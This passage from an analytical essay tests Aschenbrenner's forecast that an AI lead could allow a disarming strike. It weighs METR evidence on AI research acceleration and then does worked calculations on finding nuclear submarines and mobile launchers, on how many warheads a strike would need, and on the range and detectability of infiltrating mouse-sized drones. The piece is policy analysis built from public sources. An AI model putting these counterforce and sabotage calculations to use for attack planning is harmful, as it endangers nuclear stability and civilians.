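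How much a two-year lead helps depends on the growth rate, and Aschenbrenner gives several. In the China essay he calls growth in the "10s of percent a year" plausible. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he mentions 30 per cent a year and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". At 30 per cent, output grows by about 70 per cent in two years and nearly 14-fold in ten. With two doublings a year, it grows 16-fold in two years.

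China already produces roughly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about half as much. Aschenbrenner writes that if there is one thing China can do better than the United States, "it's building stuff". Two years of growth at 30 per cent, the more modest of his rates, would bring American output close to China's but not above it. A dominant lead in production after two years would therefore require his fastest rate. The 30 per cent rate supports his other statement, that the leader's economy would overwhelm its rivals' within a decade at most.

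### The forecast in December 2026

The software half of the forecast is holding up well. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses a measure called the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, timed by how long human experts take, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

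The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

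METR has also looked for the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on, in which AI speeds up AI research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, and METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI assistance therefore speeds up this progress about 1.8-fold, which is within the range of 1.5 to 2 that Aschenbrenner's slower version gives for 2026 or 2027.

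The match is less exact than it looks, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck seems likely to stop further acceleration, though he regrets the redaction of the analysis behind it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for that feedback loop.) The slower version still needs a threefold speed-up in 2027 or 2028 and a tenfold one a year later.

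Most of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can mark. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration since 2024 but warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's measurements, and found that at an 80 per cent success rate the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long.

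This matters more for weapons than for AI research. A model can learn programming from millions of attempts because tests show within minutes whether a program works. Nobody can test plans for a disarming strike against Russia by repeatedly carrying them out. The skills that have improved fastest bear least directly on whether such a strike would succeed, although superhuman programmers would certainly help with sensors and hacking.

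Reviewers of the essays agree that it is too early to judge the military forecast. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude check the main predictions in March 2026. Investment and algorithms were ahead of the forecast, and AGI by 2027 was unresolved but looked more credible than six months earlier. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also left AGI open in mid-2026, because no AI had yet done a whole research project alone, and classed both the intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage as pending. Forecasters who have been wrong lately have tended to be too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of AI's time horizon for the year already looked too low by early March.

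The scorecard's author counts only one clear miss, Aschenbrenner's prediction that freely available models would fall behind the secret ones. Chinese models that anyone can download were about three to six months behind the best American ones. At ten times normal speed, that lead is worth roughly two to four and a half years of military progress, far short of the gap in the Gulf War. American companies do have stronger models that they haven't released, and the lead could widen if AI research speeds up most for whoever has the most computing power, but so far the two-year lead is an assumption about the future.

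His record is also weaker where events depend on governments. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found that most of the technical forecasts had held up, but that the merger of AI companies into a national project, the trillions from Congress and the alliance of democracies had not happened. Some of those deadlines run to 2028 or later. The paper's explanation is that trends in computing follow regular curves and politics doesn't. Buying and deploying a new arsenal depends on budgets and officials as well as engineering, so his success with computing trends is less relevant to it.

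The AI boom has run into the limits of factory capacity. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that the waiting time for the largest gas turbines, which AI companies want for their data centres, has reached six years. The buyers are some of the richest companies in the world and have every reason to hurry. A country that reached superintelligence in 2028 would have to start with the same factories and order backlogs, and those factories would have to build its first robots.

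## Finding ballistic-missile submarines

Submarines at sea survive by staying hidden, and Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensor networks and analysis could find "even the quietest" of them. Sensors are improving, and AI is good at analysis. Whether that is enough to disable the submarines depends on how much of a submarine's signal reaches the sensors and on what the attacker has to do after finding it.

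### Listening for a submarine

Navies hunt submarines mostly by sound because little else travels far in seawater. According to a naval textbook on the FAS website, light is useful only over tens of metres, and even very low frequency radio waves penetrate only about 10 metres. Some sounds can cross an ocean. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo.

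DOSITS's *Sonar Equation Example*, from an educational website on underwater sound, gives the passive sonar equation:

SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 10 decibels means ten times the intensity. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver. SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is. TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on the way. NL is the background noise level, and AG, the array gain, is how much of that noise a group of underwater microphones can reject by listening in one direction.

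The operators also have to choose a detection threshold, DT, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) above which the sonar reports a contact. Munafo, in *The SONAR equations*, calls the difference between the actual SNR and this threshold the signal excess, SE = SNR − DT. The sonar detects the submarine when SE is above zero.

Suppose a sonar can just detect a slow submarine at 5 kilometres, and better software lowers its detection threshold by 10 decibels. The sonar can then tolerate 10 decibels more transmission loss. If the sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 × log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres, so the range grows by a factor of 10^(10/20), or about 3.2, to 16 kilometres. If layers of water trap the sound so that it spreads only sideways (cylindrical spreading), the loss is 10 × log₁₀(r) and the range grows tenfold, to 50 kilometres.

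| | Before | After, spherical | After, cylindrical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 5 km | 16 km | 50 km |
| Area covered by one fixed sensor | 79 km² | 785 km² | 7,850 km² |
| Sensors needed for 30 million km² | 380,000 | 38,000 | 3,800 |

The last row ignores gaps and overlaps. Its 30 million square kilometres is a round number for the open ocean where American submarines patrol. A moving searcher sweeps a strip twice as wide as its detection range, so the area it covers in a day grows only 3.2-fold or tenfold, rather than tenfold or a hundredfold. Seawater also absorbs and scatters some sound, so real gains can be smaller.

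A ten-decibel gain is hard to achieve with software. The usual method, averaging the sound over time, requires listening about a hundred times as long, and the submarine moves in the meantime. An array ten times as long could also provide the gain, but it would have to be towed. AI may find patterns that averaging misses, though no software can recover information that never reached the microphones. Navies keep the performance of their sonar secret, so outsiders can't tell how much it could still improve.

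Ordinary variations in underwater noise and transmission loss can exceed 10 decibels. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Off Hainan Island, a small change in direction can change the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. In the Barents Sea, growing ship traffic has recently raised the noise by about 10 decibels a decade. The simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warming water will shorten detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

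### Magnetism, wakes and satellites

A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance. Stefanick puts the detection range at about a kilometre. Some researchers claim 6 kilometres for new quantum sensors, which would require 216 times the sensitivity. An article from City St George's, University of London, raises the possibility of detection from tens of kilometres away. At 30 kilometres the sensor would have to be 27,000 times as sensitive, and it would then pick up many other magnetic disturbances, including those from decoys. In an undergraduate thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) found that such sensors may improve detection but are unlikely to upset deterrence.

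A moving submarine also leaves a wake that sometimes reaches the surface, where radar satellites can detect it even through cloud. The effect is strongest when the submarine is fast and shallow, but missile submarines patrol slowly and deep. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell dramatically under those conditions, and also in high wind.

Lidar, which bounces laser pulses off objects, could detect even a stationary submarine. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the policy researcher Pimpale, puts its present depth limit at about 200 metres. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts, firing about 2,000 pulses a second, to be sure of hitting a hull 10 metres across several times in one pass. The laser would scan a single line along the satellite's path. With lines 100 metres apart, close enough to cross most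 170-metre hulls, it would sweep about 60,000 square kilometres a day and need about 500 days to cover 30 million square kilometres, even if it never passed over land.

Five hundred satellites could therefore search everywhere once a day, and a superpower could afford that many. But lidar doesn't work through cloud. If each of eight submarines had an even chance of clear sky above it, all eight would be visible at once about once in 256 tries. Pimpale points out that an attacker can wait for good weather, but the wait for clear skies over two oceans might be long.

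The most speculative detection method Pimpale considers relies on neutrinos, which reactors emit and no shield can stop. Pimpale puts a submarine reactor's output at about 10¹⁸ neutrinos a second. At that rate, a 50,000-tonne water detector 100 kilometres away would register fewer than ten a year. Pimpale hopes quantum effects might allow vastly smaller detectors, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

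### Finding, following and sinking

An attacker has to find every submarine, keep track of them all and sink them at nearly the same moment. Finding a submarine even once depends on chance, because it can move into water that the searcher has already covered. If a systematic search of the area would take time T, the probability of finding a randomly moving submarine within time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T). A search that would take ten days against a stationary submarine therefore needs about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding a moving one, and 46 days for a 99 per cent chance.

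The contact soon goes out of date. A submarine moving at 5 knots can be anywhere within 9 kilometres of the contact after an hour and within about 220 kilometres after a day, an area of some 150,000 square kilometres. Satellites that search once a day would mostly have to start over each time. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, accepts this and argues that only underwater drones could track submarines consistently.

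Following a submarine with passive sonar is difficult because the sonar gives the submarine's direction but not its distance. The pursuer must manoeuvre to work out the distance, so it has to be faster than its target while staying quiet. Stefanick doubts that drones will have the endurance or speed for this in the next decade or two.

A dense network of sensors would not need to follow submarines, but it would produce false alarms. If 380,000 sensors each made one decision a minute, they would make about 550 million a day. With one error per million decisions, operators would get about 550 false alarms a day while looking for eight or nine submarines. They could remove most of these by comparing neighbouring sensors, but only if the sensors could communicate, which is difficult underwater. Stefanick notes that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose the real target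 however much computing power it has.

Pimpale writes that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, or about 3.6 kilometres. At 5 knots a submarine travels 1.5 kilometres in ten minutes and 4.6 in half an hour, so a missile that landed half an hour after the last position report could miss. If the crew had warning and accelerated to 20 knots, the submarine would be out of range in six minutes. A drone already alongside the submarine could attack without that delay.

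In 2025, engineers at a Chinese helicopter institute described an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent, the South China Morning Post reported. According to Asia Times, two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target's signature. Disarming a country is also harder than finding one submarine. Even if the figure is right and the hunts are independent, there is a one in three chance that at least one of eight submarines would escape, and the average American boat in service carries about 80 warheads.

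### The case for transparent oceans

In the mid-1980s, American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines so closely that, according to the admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones, and the US Navy had about 96 attack submarines. A large technological lead therefore made the Soviet fleet vulnerable. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China, but does not discuss a rival that is years behind in AI.

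*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses submarines to show how AI could upset military planning. In its scenario, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. A century's worth of progress would then arrive by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines makes its first patrol. Those submarines should serve until around the 2080s, so sensing in 2040 would be some fifty years ahead of what their designers had to plan for.

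This is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting when it might happen. The example does identify a real problem for the defender, because sensors and software can change in months while a submarine's hull lasts for decades. Pimpale thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design work. But the example covers only the speed of research, not detection range. Although sonar has improved since the Cold War, Stefanick finds that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking because submarines have become quieter at a faster rate.

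Pimpale makes the most detailed case and estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could field a useful surveillance system in two to four years. The system would combine better sonar processing, radar and lidar satellites, magnetic sensors and underwater drones. Pimpale agrees that none of these would be enough alone, and that submarines would probably keep the advantage if only sonar software improved. The estimate depends on AI making the equipment cheap to manufacture, which Pimpale calls the biggest uncertainty. An attacker might also accept losing track of one submarine if it trusted its missile defence.

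Some forecasters expect the oceans to become transparent, leaving submarines easy to find, even without superintelligence. Asia Times cites a researcher named Stupples, who estimates that this could happen in the mid-2030s. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University report, looked as far ahead as the 2050s and warned in its subtitle that the task of hiding submarines from new sensors "may be insuperable".

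### The case against

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, respond to Aschenbrenner by name. They expect AGI to improve sensors, perhaps dramatically, but argue that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. They consider this a reason to doubt his claim but say he could be right. They give no figures, but the sonar equation illustrates their point. A better algorithm changes the detection threshold, but the source level depends on how the submarine is built, and the transmission loss and most of the noise depend on the sea.

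The argument is strong against a few distant sensors but weaker against a great many close ones, because sound fades less over short distances. Covering 30 million square kilometres with sensors that have a range of 5 kilometres would take hundreds of thousands of them, far fewer than the millions or billions of drones that Aschenbrenner imagines. The attacker would still have to power them, connect them and place them across two oceans without the other side noticing. Months of faster research would mainly provide better software, so superintelligence would help most here if it could build things quickly. This puts submarine detection in the strong-lead version of his claim.

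*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), the most thorough recent study, found that of the most often cited technologies, only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection. It concluded that the gains look "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier summary, Sanchez wrote that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the factors that now limit detection, while satellites and lidar would need implausible advances. Stefanick likewise expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

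Both forecasts assume that research continues at roughly its normal pace. If AI sped it up tenfold, 20 years of progress would take two. The findings that depend on missing engineering, such as those on satellites, are therefore less secure in Aschenbrenner's scenario. The limits set by the cube law, cloud and ocean noise would remain. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, acknowledges that AI might also invent a method nobody has thought of.

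The defender can respond by playing submarine recordings underwater to create false targets. In shallow water, a distant listener has trouble distinguishing these recordings from a real submarine. Russia has presented an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. Missile submarines can also pass over friendly sensors to expose anything following them.

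Near its own coast, the defender can search for the attack submarines that are hunting its missile submarines. Suppose an attack submarine would take 30 days on average to find its target, while the defender's sensors would take 10 days to find the attack submarine. The defender then has a 75 per cent chance of finding the attack submarine first. Doubling the number of sensors raises that to about 86 per cent. Stefanick expects new technology to favour the defender for this reason, but assumes that both sides will improve in parallel. An attacker with an 18-year technological lead might have drones that the defender's sensors couldn't detect.

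### American, Russian and Chinese submarines

The quietest current nuclear submarines are probably American, so Aschenbrenner's sentence, taken literally, describes a threat to the United States. A country wanting to disarm China could succeed with less capable submarine detection.

American missile submarines patrol the Atlantic and Pacific alone and rely on the size of the ocean to stay hidden. An attacker would have to search nearly all of it, which would require satellites or huge sensor networks. China has an initiative called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that public information about it is too limited for firm conclusions. If China could find the American submarines, following them might be easier than following Russian ones, because no friendly fleet surrounds them.

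Russia keeps its missile submarines in protected waters called bastions, mainly in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where its ships, aircraft and seabed sensors guard against intruders. An attacker therefore has much less water to search, but that water is noisy, and satellite radar and lidar can't see through the ice in the Arctic. Russia's newest missile submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones and would probably be the hardest to track, even though their general location is known.

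China looks the most vulnerable. It has only six missile submarines, which probably stay in the South China Sea and other waters close to home. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated them noisier than Cold War-era Russian attack submarines. They have improved since, and a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. Cloud is less of an obstacle to finding such a small fleet. If two boats were at sea and each had a 50% chance of clear sky, lidar could detect both a quarter of the time, provided they were shallow enough.

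The bastions of China's submarines are the best reason to doubt that an American attack would work. A sensor network would have to operate there for weeks or months, within reach of Chinese ships and aircraft. According to a Chinese naval article summarised by Erickson (2025), the existing American surveillance system could fail if it lost enough nodes, and the Chinese navy should acquire equipment to destroy them. If China attacked a new network early, the United States would lose track of the submarines and China would already be on alert.

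## Finding mobile missile launchers

Finding mobile launchers is very different from finding submarines, though Aschenbrenner's brief aside treats them alike. Radar and light pass through air, and a launcher has to stay on firm ground inside a known country, so a satellite can photograph one quite easily. The difficulty is telling it apart from the other trucks in the picture. There are also more launchers to find, since Russia and China have 330 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and only 19 missile submarines. The two countries also control the roads the launchers use.

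The launchers also matter more to those two countries. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes mobile missiles, rather than submarines, as their main way of making sure they can retaliate.

### How launchers hide

Pimpale points out that both countries usually keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime. The garrisons' locations are known, so a surprise strike would not have to track the launchers. This is the attacker's best case, but it requires a rival that suspects nothing. A government that believed it was about to lose a race to superintelligence would probably have sent its launchers out already. Satellites watching the garrisons could spot preparations to leave, and Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that this might tempt an attacker to strike before the launchers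 left.

Once launchers disperse, crews can hide them in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said in the 80,000 Hours interview that launchers can move in short bursts, at night or under heavy cloud. North Korea keeps many of its launchers underground in narrow, dead-end mountain valleys, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

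Another method is to make the real launcher look ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran write that even with the sharpest satellite pictures, an observer could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

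### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

The area to search for a mobile launcher grows after each sighting, as it does for a submarine. If the launcher can travel at speed v in any direction, the area after time t is π(vt)², so doubling the delay quadruples it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a launcher that could cover five miles in ten minutes left its pursuers 78 square miles to search.

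The table assumes that launchers travel at 40 kilometres an hour. Its last column shows how many warheads an attacker would need to blanket the possible positions of China's 132 intercontinental launchers if each warhead covered 50 square kilometres, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Time since last seen | Farthest distance | Area for one launcher | Warheads for 132 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
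| 10 minutes | 7 km | 140 km² | 370 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 3,300 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 13,300 |

The United States has about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces. On these assumptions, it would run out if the sightings were more than about 22 minutes old when the warheads landed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker would need missiles fired from close by or weapons it could redirect in flight.

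Real roads change these numbers. A launcher on a single mountain road can only go forwards or back, so the length of road to search grows in proportion to the time, not its square. The search circles of launchers from the same garrison would also overlap. But if a launcher drives into a tunnel with several exits, the attacker has to watch all of them until it comes out.

### Satellites, aircraft and radio signals

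Ordinary photographic satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four fixed targets, all American submarine and bomber bases, and found that satellites could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. The company Planet had 21 small satellites that photographed a given spot about six times a day on average, and it planned to increase this to as many as 30 times a day. Even 30 evenly spaced photographs a day would be 48 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive 32 kilometres.

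Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode produces a detailed image of the ground, which helps find parked vehicles. Another detects moving objects by the change in frequency of the echo, but it loses anything that stops or moves very slowly. If crews drive briefly and then halt, the attacker has to use both modes and match the results.

Coverage has been the expensive part of finding mobile launchers. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The system could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra satellite would have cost roughly $1 billion.

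Radar satellites are now much cheaper, but not dramatically cheaper for the amount of ground they search. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that small radars like these search about a hundredth as much ground as the ones in the 2007 study. Matching 88 of the large satellites would therefore take some 8,800 small ones and cost $44 billion to $88 billion. The small ones would pass over each place far more often.

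Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, mostly by automating engineering and paperwork. The 8,800 satellites would then cost less than $10 billion, well within a superpower's budget. SpaceX already had more than 5,800 communications satellites in orbit in April 2024, so the number is also plausible. Near-continuous radar coverage is one of the more believable parts of the strong-lead version of Aschenbrenner's claim. But a rival would see the satellites being launched and could start digging tunnels to hide its launchers.

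Radar aircraft get a better view because they are closer, but they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences threaten them in war. Groups of satellites can also locate radio transmitters by comparing the signals they receive. Launcher crews can make this harder by keeping transmissions very short or using land lines. They could also set out hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every real one, and generative AI would make the false traffic more convincing.

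### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

The coalition's long hunt for mobile launchers largely failed in the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as his example of a decisive technological lead. Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study, gives the most detailed account of the hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq's fixed launch sites first, but Iraq relied entirely on mobile launchers. Its crews had cut the time needed to set up and fire from as much as 90 minutes to under half an hour. They hid in gullies and under motorway bridges, and they put out convincing decoys, some of them made in East Germany. Aircrews on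 patrol saw mobile launchers 42 times but located them well enough to release weapons only eight times. When British commandos on the ground found a target, aircraft took 50 minutes or more to attack it.

American commanders announced during the war that they had knocked out 16 mobile launchers, according to Time. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official postwar study, accepted that aircraft might have destroyed a few, but found "no indisputable proof" that they had hit any real launchers rather than decoys, trucks and other similar-looking objects. United Nations inspectors later found that Iraq still had between 10 and 19 mobile launchers, depending on the source and on whether parts are counted.

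The U.S. Department of Defense (1996) credited the hunt with reducing Iraq's launches from five a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. The RAND study is more sceptical. Commandos operated only in western Iraq, from which Iraq fired at Israel, but after the first week Iraq fired at Israel about as often as at the Arab states. This is evidence against the commandos having had an effect, but it is weaker evidence about the aircraft, which patrolled both launch areas. Launches also increased again in the last week, which suggests that the crews had adapted.

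Slowing the launches helped in 1991 because each Scud did little damage, but it would help far less in a nuclear war. Coalition aircraft mostly waited for a launch and then chased the launcher, whereas a disarming strike has to destroy each launcher before it fires. The coalition also never knew how many launchers Iraq had. It initially estimated 36, which a Pentagon study later judged too low. An attacker who doesn't know the total can't know whether every launcher has been destroyed.

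Today's sensors are far better than the coalition's were, and a nuclear warhead doesn't need to land as close to the launcher as a bomb does. But the coalition controlled the air over western Iraq, which is largely open desert and covers about 75,000 square kilometres. China is nearly 130 times as big and has mountains, forests and heavy traffic.

The same hiding methods worked in Kosovo in 1999. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) found that civilian traffic, woods and built-up areas gave effective cover, especially to long-range mobile missiles.

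### Israel and Iran in 2025

Israel did much better in its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. Its aircraft and drones operated over western Iran, and on the fourth day its military said it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total. Iran launched fewer missiles as the war went on. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* treats the Israeli strikes and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers the same month as signs that strategic forces are becoming more vulnerable, which is a worry for China.

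Even so, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and was still firing on the last morning. The figure of 120 is the attacker's own count, like the 16 launchers claimed in 1991. Israel got its results by flying over the launch areas for days after the war had begun, and a country trying to disarm Russia or China would not have that much time. The war is good evidence that hunting has improved since 1991, but it doesn't show that anyone can find every launcher before the first one fires.

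### Scholars' estimates

In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case against relying on concealment. Lieber writes in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate weapons have undercut hardened shelters, and that a revolution in remote sensing has undercut hiding. A review on the academic forum ISSF stresses their point that sensors now watch persistently and send data in real time. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, likewise describes a growing American ability to attack other countries' mobile nuclear forces.

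Lieber and Press analysed mobile launchers in North Korea, which has about 120,000 square kilometres of land and few good roads. American and South Korean aircraft can watch much of it from outside its airspace. Their argument is persuasive there, but Russia is about 140 times as large, and most of it is too far from the border for aircraft outside its airspace to see.

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 or by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In every case its ability to retaliate was "far from assured". So a disarming strike on China may have been conceivable without superintelligence, yet nobody attempted one. Wu concludes that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. The 2010 result is out of date because China's arsenal has since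 more than doubled, to about 620 warheads.

More recent work is less favourable to the attacker. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces a set of studies on new technology and nuclear retaliation, including one on mobile missiles. Together, they suggest that American prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war, let alone of disarming a rival, are "poor and declining". But these studies project ordinary rates of progress, and none assumes that only one side has superintelligence.

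### What AI image analysis changes

Lalwani's colleague Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the United States probably already collects more pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide material for training software to recognise them. AI could search the whole collection and flag likely launchers within minutes.

Faster image analysis would greatly shrink the area a launcher could be in when a missile arrives. Suppose analysts need 30 minutes to find a launcher in a new satellite image, and a missile then takes 10 minutes to arrive. After 40 minutes the launcher could be anywhere in about 2,230 square kilometres. If AI cut the analysis to one minute, the total delay would be 11 minutes and the area would be about 170 square kilometres, 13 times smaller. This improvement needs no new satellites or factories, and Winter-Levy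 notes that a rival might not notice it. It is therefore one of the few proposed advances against mobile launchers that could help a country with an AI lead of only months.

Faster analysis doesn't help if no satellite was overhead or the launcher was in a tunnel. It also doesn't settle which of several similar vehicles is real. If China built five good decoys for each of its 132 launchers, an attacker would have 792 vehicles to follow or destroy. A superintelligence might learn to spot the fakes by their heat or movement. But a state can keep its best disguises for wartime, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, so the software might have no data on them before the day of the attack.

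Pimpale thinks that satellites and AI analysis could find most dispersed launchers, but concedes that the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Finding and destroying 95 per cent of Russia's dispersed launchers would still leave about ten, with some 30 warheads between them. Pimpale's plan relies on missile defence to stop the missiles that surviving launchers fire.

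## Small drones that infiltrate and sabotage

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes "millions or billions" of mouse-sized drones that would enter a rival's territory, find its nuclear forces, disable them and kill the people who command them. A drone that could both find a launcher and disable it would remove the delay between sighting and strike that protects mobile missiles. Drones already inside the country would also produce no missile launch for warning satellites to detect. The four jobs make very different demands on a machine that weighs about 20 grams, as much as a house mouse.

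### Getting in

The closest existing military machine is the Black Hornet, a palm-sized helicopter that soldiers use for scouting. The Black Hornet 4 weighs 70 grams and can fly for over 30 minutes and more than three kilometres, according to ASDNews' *Teledyne FLIR Defense Unveils Multiple Upgrades* (2025). The Black Hornet 3 could fly for 25 minutes and two kilometres, according to Vergun's US Army article *Small, birdlike UAS to provide eyes in the sky for Soldiers* (2018). But it weighed only 32 grams, according to Shephard Media's *Black Hornet 4 nano-UAS described as the previous version 'on steroids'* (2023), so the newer model is further from the weight of a mouse.

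The three-kilometre limit probably has more to do with radio contact than with the battery. The manufacturer, Teledyne FLIR, gives a top speed of 10 metres a second, so half an hour of flight could cover up to 18 kilometres one way. A drone with wings would do better. The range of a battery-powered aircraft is roughly

R = e × f × (L/D) × η ÷ g

Here e is the energy stored in a kilogram of battery, f is the battery's share of the drone's weight, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, η is the efficiency of the motor and propeller, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Good lithium batteries store about 900,000 joules per kilogram. A drone with half its weight in batteries, lift five times its drag, and a motor and propeller that are 50 per cent efficient would fly about 115 kilometres.

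The formula doesn't include the aircraft's weight, so a small drone doesn't have to have a short range. In practice, very small wings and motors waste a lot of energy, and these values are optimistic for a 20-gram machine that also needs a camera, a computer and an explosive. China's silo field near Yumen is more than 1,500 kilometres from the sea and more than 200 kilometres from Mongolia, the nearest foreign territory. Drones with current batteries would need lorries, aircraft or people to carry them most of the way.

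Cold is another limit. The Black Hornet 4 works down to −20°C, according to Army Technology. Russia keeps mobile launchers near Irkutsk in Siberia, where January nights are typically about that cold.

### Finding the weapons without being noticed

Once the drones are inside the target country, their number matters more than their range. A billion drones spread evenly over China would be about 100 per square kilometre. Defense Daily reports that the Black Hornet 4 can detect things up to 300 metres away with its daytime camera and 125 metres away with its thermal sensor. A launcher is large and should be visible from farther away, but trees, buildings and hills would often hide it, so the table uses those distances unchanged. It also ignores overlaps between neighbouring drones.

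The last column gives the highest chance of discovery each drone could have for the attacker to be 95 per cent sure that none would be found.

| Drones | Total weight | Per km² of China | Area in view by day | Area in view at night | Highest chance of discovery per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 tonnes | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 20 tonnes | 0.1 | 3% | 0.5% | 1 in 20 million |
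| 10 million | 200 tonnes | 1 | 29% | 5% | 1 in 200 million |
| 100 million | 2,000 tonnes | 10 | all | 51% | 1 in 2 billion |
| 1 billion | 20,000 tonnes | 100 | all | all | 1 in 20 billion |

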